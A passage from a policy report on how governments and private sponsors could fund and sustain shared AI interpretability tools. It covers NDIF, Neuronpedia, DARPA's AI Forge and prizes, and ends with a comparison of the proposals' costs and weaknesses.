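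Neuronpedia is better protected, because Lin has released its code and much of its data. If the site closed, a university with servers and someone who understood the code could restart it. NDIF faces a similar risk when its grant ends in 2028. A funder could reduce the damage in each case by requiring public copies of all files and labels, a year's notice before closure and a named organisation that has agreed to take over.

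### Proposals for public support

The Federation of American Scientists' *Accelerating AI Interpretability To Promote U.S. Technological Leadership* makes the broadest set of proposals. Its main argument is that the government won't be able to trust AI in high-stakes work until people understand it better. It recommends three kinds of action:

- Investment in basic research through grants, prizes, tax credits and promises to buy successful tools. An advance market commitment, for example, guarantees a buyer before anyone has built the product.
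- Research agreements in which federal agencies, AI companies and interpretability groups look for weaknesses in models for high-stakes uses and try to fix them.
- A preference for interpretable systems when agencies buy AI, which they could apply by counting a system's opacity as a cost.

Suppose an agency following the procurement idea receives a $9 million bid for an opaque system and a $10 million bid for one it can inspect. If it expects hidden faults in the opaque system to cost $2 million, it adjusts that bid to $11 million and chooses the other system. But there is no agreed way to calculate the cost of hidden faults. The memo acknowledges that ranking systems by interpretability is currently hard and that standard measures may be premature.

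Bau, McGrath and colleagues (2025) wrote *AI Dominance Requires Interpretability and Standards for Transparency and Security* in response to the US government's request for ideas for its AI Action Plan. They asked for sustained funding for NDIF and similar projects, a working group on interpretability and control at the standards agency NIST, and dedicated public computing for interpretability research. They also proposed a standard under which developers would keep their weights but let outsiders run code inside the model. Their argument is partly about competition with China. Researchers studied the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 because OpenAI gave no access to the internals of its reasoning models.

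The response came from people with an interest in the outcome. David Bau directs NDIF, Tom McGrath co-founded Goodfire, and Sarah Schwettmann co-founded Transluce, which audits models for developers and governments. They disclosed these roles, and people who build such tools are well placed to know what they need. But the response gives no budget, and its claim that with the right tools "no cognitive mystery is beyond reach" goes well beyond the evidence from audits.

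Some of what both documents called for has since appeared in federal policy. Axios' *AI and quantum lead White House research priorities* (2025) reported that a White House memo on research priorities listed AI interpretability. In June 2026 the defence research agency DARPA and NSF launched a programme for university research on interpretability, control and resistance to attack. DARPA's *AI Forge* (2026) justifies the programme on public-good grounds, arguing that companies neglect these problems because they lack immediate commercial payoff.

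AI Forge is meant to give universities access to large-scale computing and the most advanced models. A non-profit will run a forum of companies, universities and government bodies that chooses and manages the projects. DARPA received nearly 130 responses to its first call for information. According to Griffin (2026), *DARPA and NSF Just Launched AI Forge*, each project will receive $750,000 to $3 million, the upper end of which is a third of NDIF's whole grant.

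Private sponsors can run prizes without waiting for Congress. Martian, an AI company, has offered $1 million for interpretability work focused on models that write code, because people can check an explanation by testing the code. It wants methods that show what causes a model's behavior, help engineers, apply to more than one model and work on the largest models.

Blomquist and colleagues consider sharing across borders but deliberately recommend no policies. They describe three ways countries can supply a global public good, each suited to a different part of interpretability. Only one group needs to discover a new method. Dictionaries for many models need contributions from many groups. If one poorly inspected model can cause harm everywhere, the country with the weakest auditors matters most, so other countries have a reason to help it.

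Files are already easy to share across borders. Neuronpedia, an American site, hosts dictionaries from Alibaba and Fudan University, and anyone anywhere can download Google's. Computing time and expertise are harder to share, as NDIF's eligibility rule shows. An international agreement would help most if it opened shared computing to foreign auditors and trained people to use it. Blomquist and colleagues suggest using trusted intermediaries for findings that are too sensitive to publish. Such intermediaries might also suit work on closed models.

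### How the proposals fare against the main objections

Tools can go out of date before a grant ends. A four-year programme that began in 2022 would have trained its first dictionaries on models nobody uses now. This is a strong objection to funding any particular kind of artifact, but it applies much less to NDIF, which can run whatever analysis a user writes. DARPA plans to revise its research challenges every six months. Funders who offer prizes avoid paying for an abandoned method, but the prizes don't cover maintenance of the winning one.

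Public money can also help companies that don't need it. A tax credit for interpretability research would reward Anthropic and Google for work they already do. AI Forge offers companies the chance to "leverage the brainpower of the nation's top university talent". That may be a fair exchange for access to their models, provided that everyone can use the results. According to EverGlade's *DARPA and NSF Launch AI Forge Initiative*, universities should expect to share their intellectual property with the forum's members, preferably through open-source licences. If a project shares its tools only with members, taxpayers will have funded a club good. Requiring open licences, except for tools that pose a specific danger, would solve most of this problem.

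Blomquist and colleagues also raise the opposite concern, that companies may invest less if they have to give away what they develop, and that the leading developers may feel less responsible for safety if everyone is responsible for it. Paying outsiders to build and check shared tools avoids weakening companies' incentive to invest, but governments shouldn't treat that spending as a substitute for developers' own work on the models they sell.

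The doubtful value of current tools is a harder objection to answer. DARPA states that "interpretability methods do not currently scale", and in the auditing experiments, public dictionaries helped less than cheap techniques such as asking a model to continue raw text. A funder could reasonably decide to improve the methods before paying for thousands more dictionaries. But weak results are also a reason to fund independent tests, which cost little and can keep larger sums from going to tools that don't work. A programme could reserve a fixed share of its budget, perhaps a tenth, for tests by people who had no part in building the tools.

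None of the proposals would force a developer to open a closed model. In 2024 Bau hoped that closed-model companies would join NDIF, and he planned download limits that would make stealing a large model take months or years, but NDIF still runs only open models. Government purchasing is more likely to work, because an agency can refuse to buy a system if the agency's auditors can't read its activations. The Federation of American Scientists doesn't ask for this condition, but it would fit the preference for interpretable systems in the federation's memo and would be easier to judge than a ranking.

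| Proposal | Cost, where known | If methods change | Who else gains | Effect on closed models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continue NDIF | $2.25 million a year at the present rate | Users can run new methods | Universities; developers of open models | Only if developers join |
| AI Forge projects | $750,000 to $3 million each | DARPA revises the challenges every six months | AI companies; defence agencies | Possible, if model access includes activations |
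| Prizes | $1 million for Martian's | Pay only for results | Winners and sponsors | None |
| Tax credits | No estimate | Companies choose the methods | Large developers | None |
| Procurement preference | No estimate | Agencies must update their measures | Developers that already invest in interpretability | Possible, through contract terms |
| Cross-border sharing | No estimate | Partners must keep adding new models | Countries with few auditors | Limited, through intermediaries |

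Of these, continuing to fund shared hosting seems the best use of a small budget. It costs little by AI standards, it doesn't depend on dictionaries succeeding, and no company has an obvious reason to provide it for everyone. Independent testing is a close second. Tax credits look weakest, because most of the money would probably go to work that companies would have done anyway.

The usefulness of shared hosting depends on developers continuing to publish model weights. The Next Web's *White House tech strategy leaves open-weight AI off its critical list* reports that the government's August 2026 technology strategy names 15 critical areas without mentioning open weights. The government describes the strategy's lists as incomplete, and a separate AI plan is still due. If American developers publish fewer capable models, auditors with public tools will increasingly practise on Chinese ones,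 as researchers did with DeepSeek R1.
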